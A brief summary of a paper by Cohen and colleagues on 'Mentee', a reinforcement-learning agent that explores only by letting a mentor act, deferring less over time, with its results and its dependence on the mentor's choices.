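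Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act for it. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability of deferring falls to zero over time. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and in a simple simulation with a weak mentor it did better than both the mentor and agents that explore for themselves. But it is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and if the mentor never pulls the right lever, Mentee may never learn that lever's reward.
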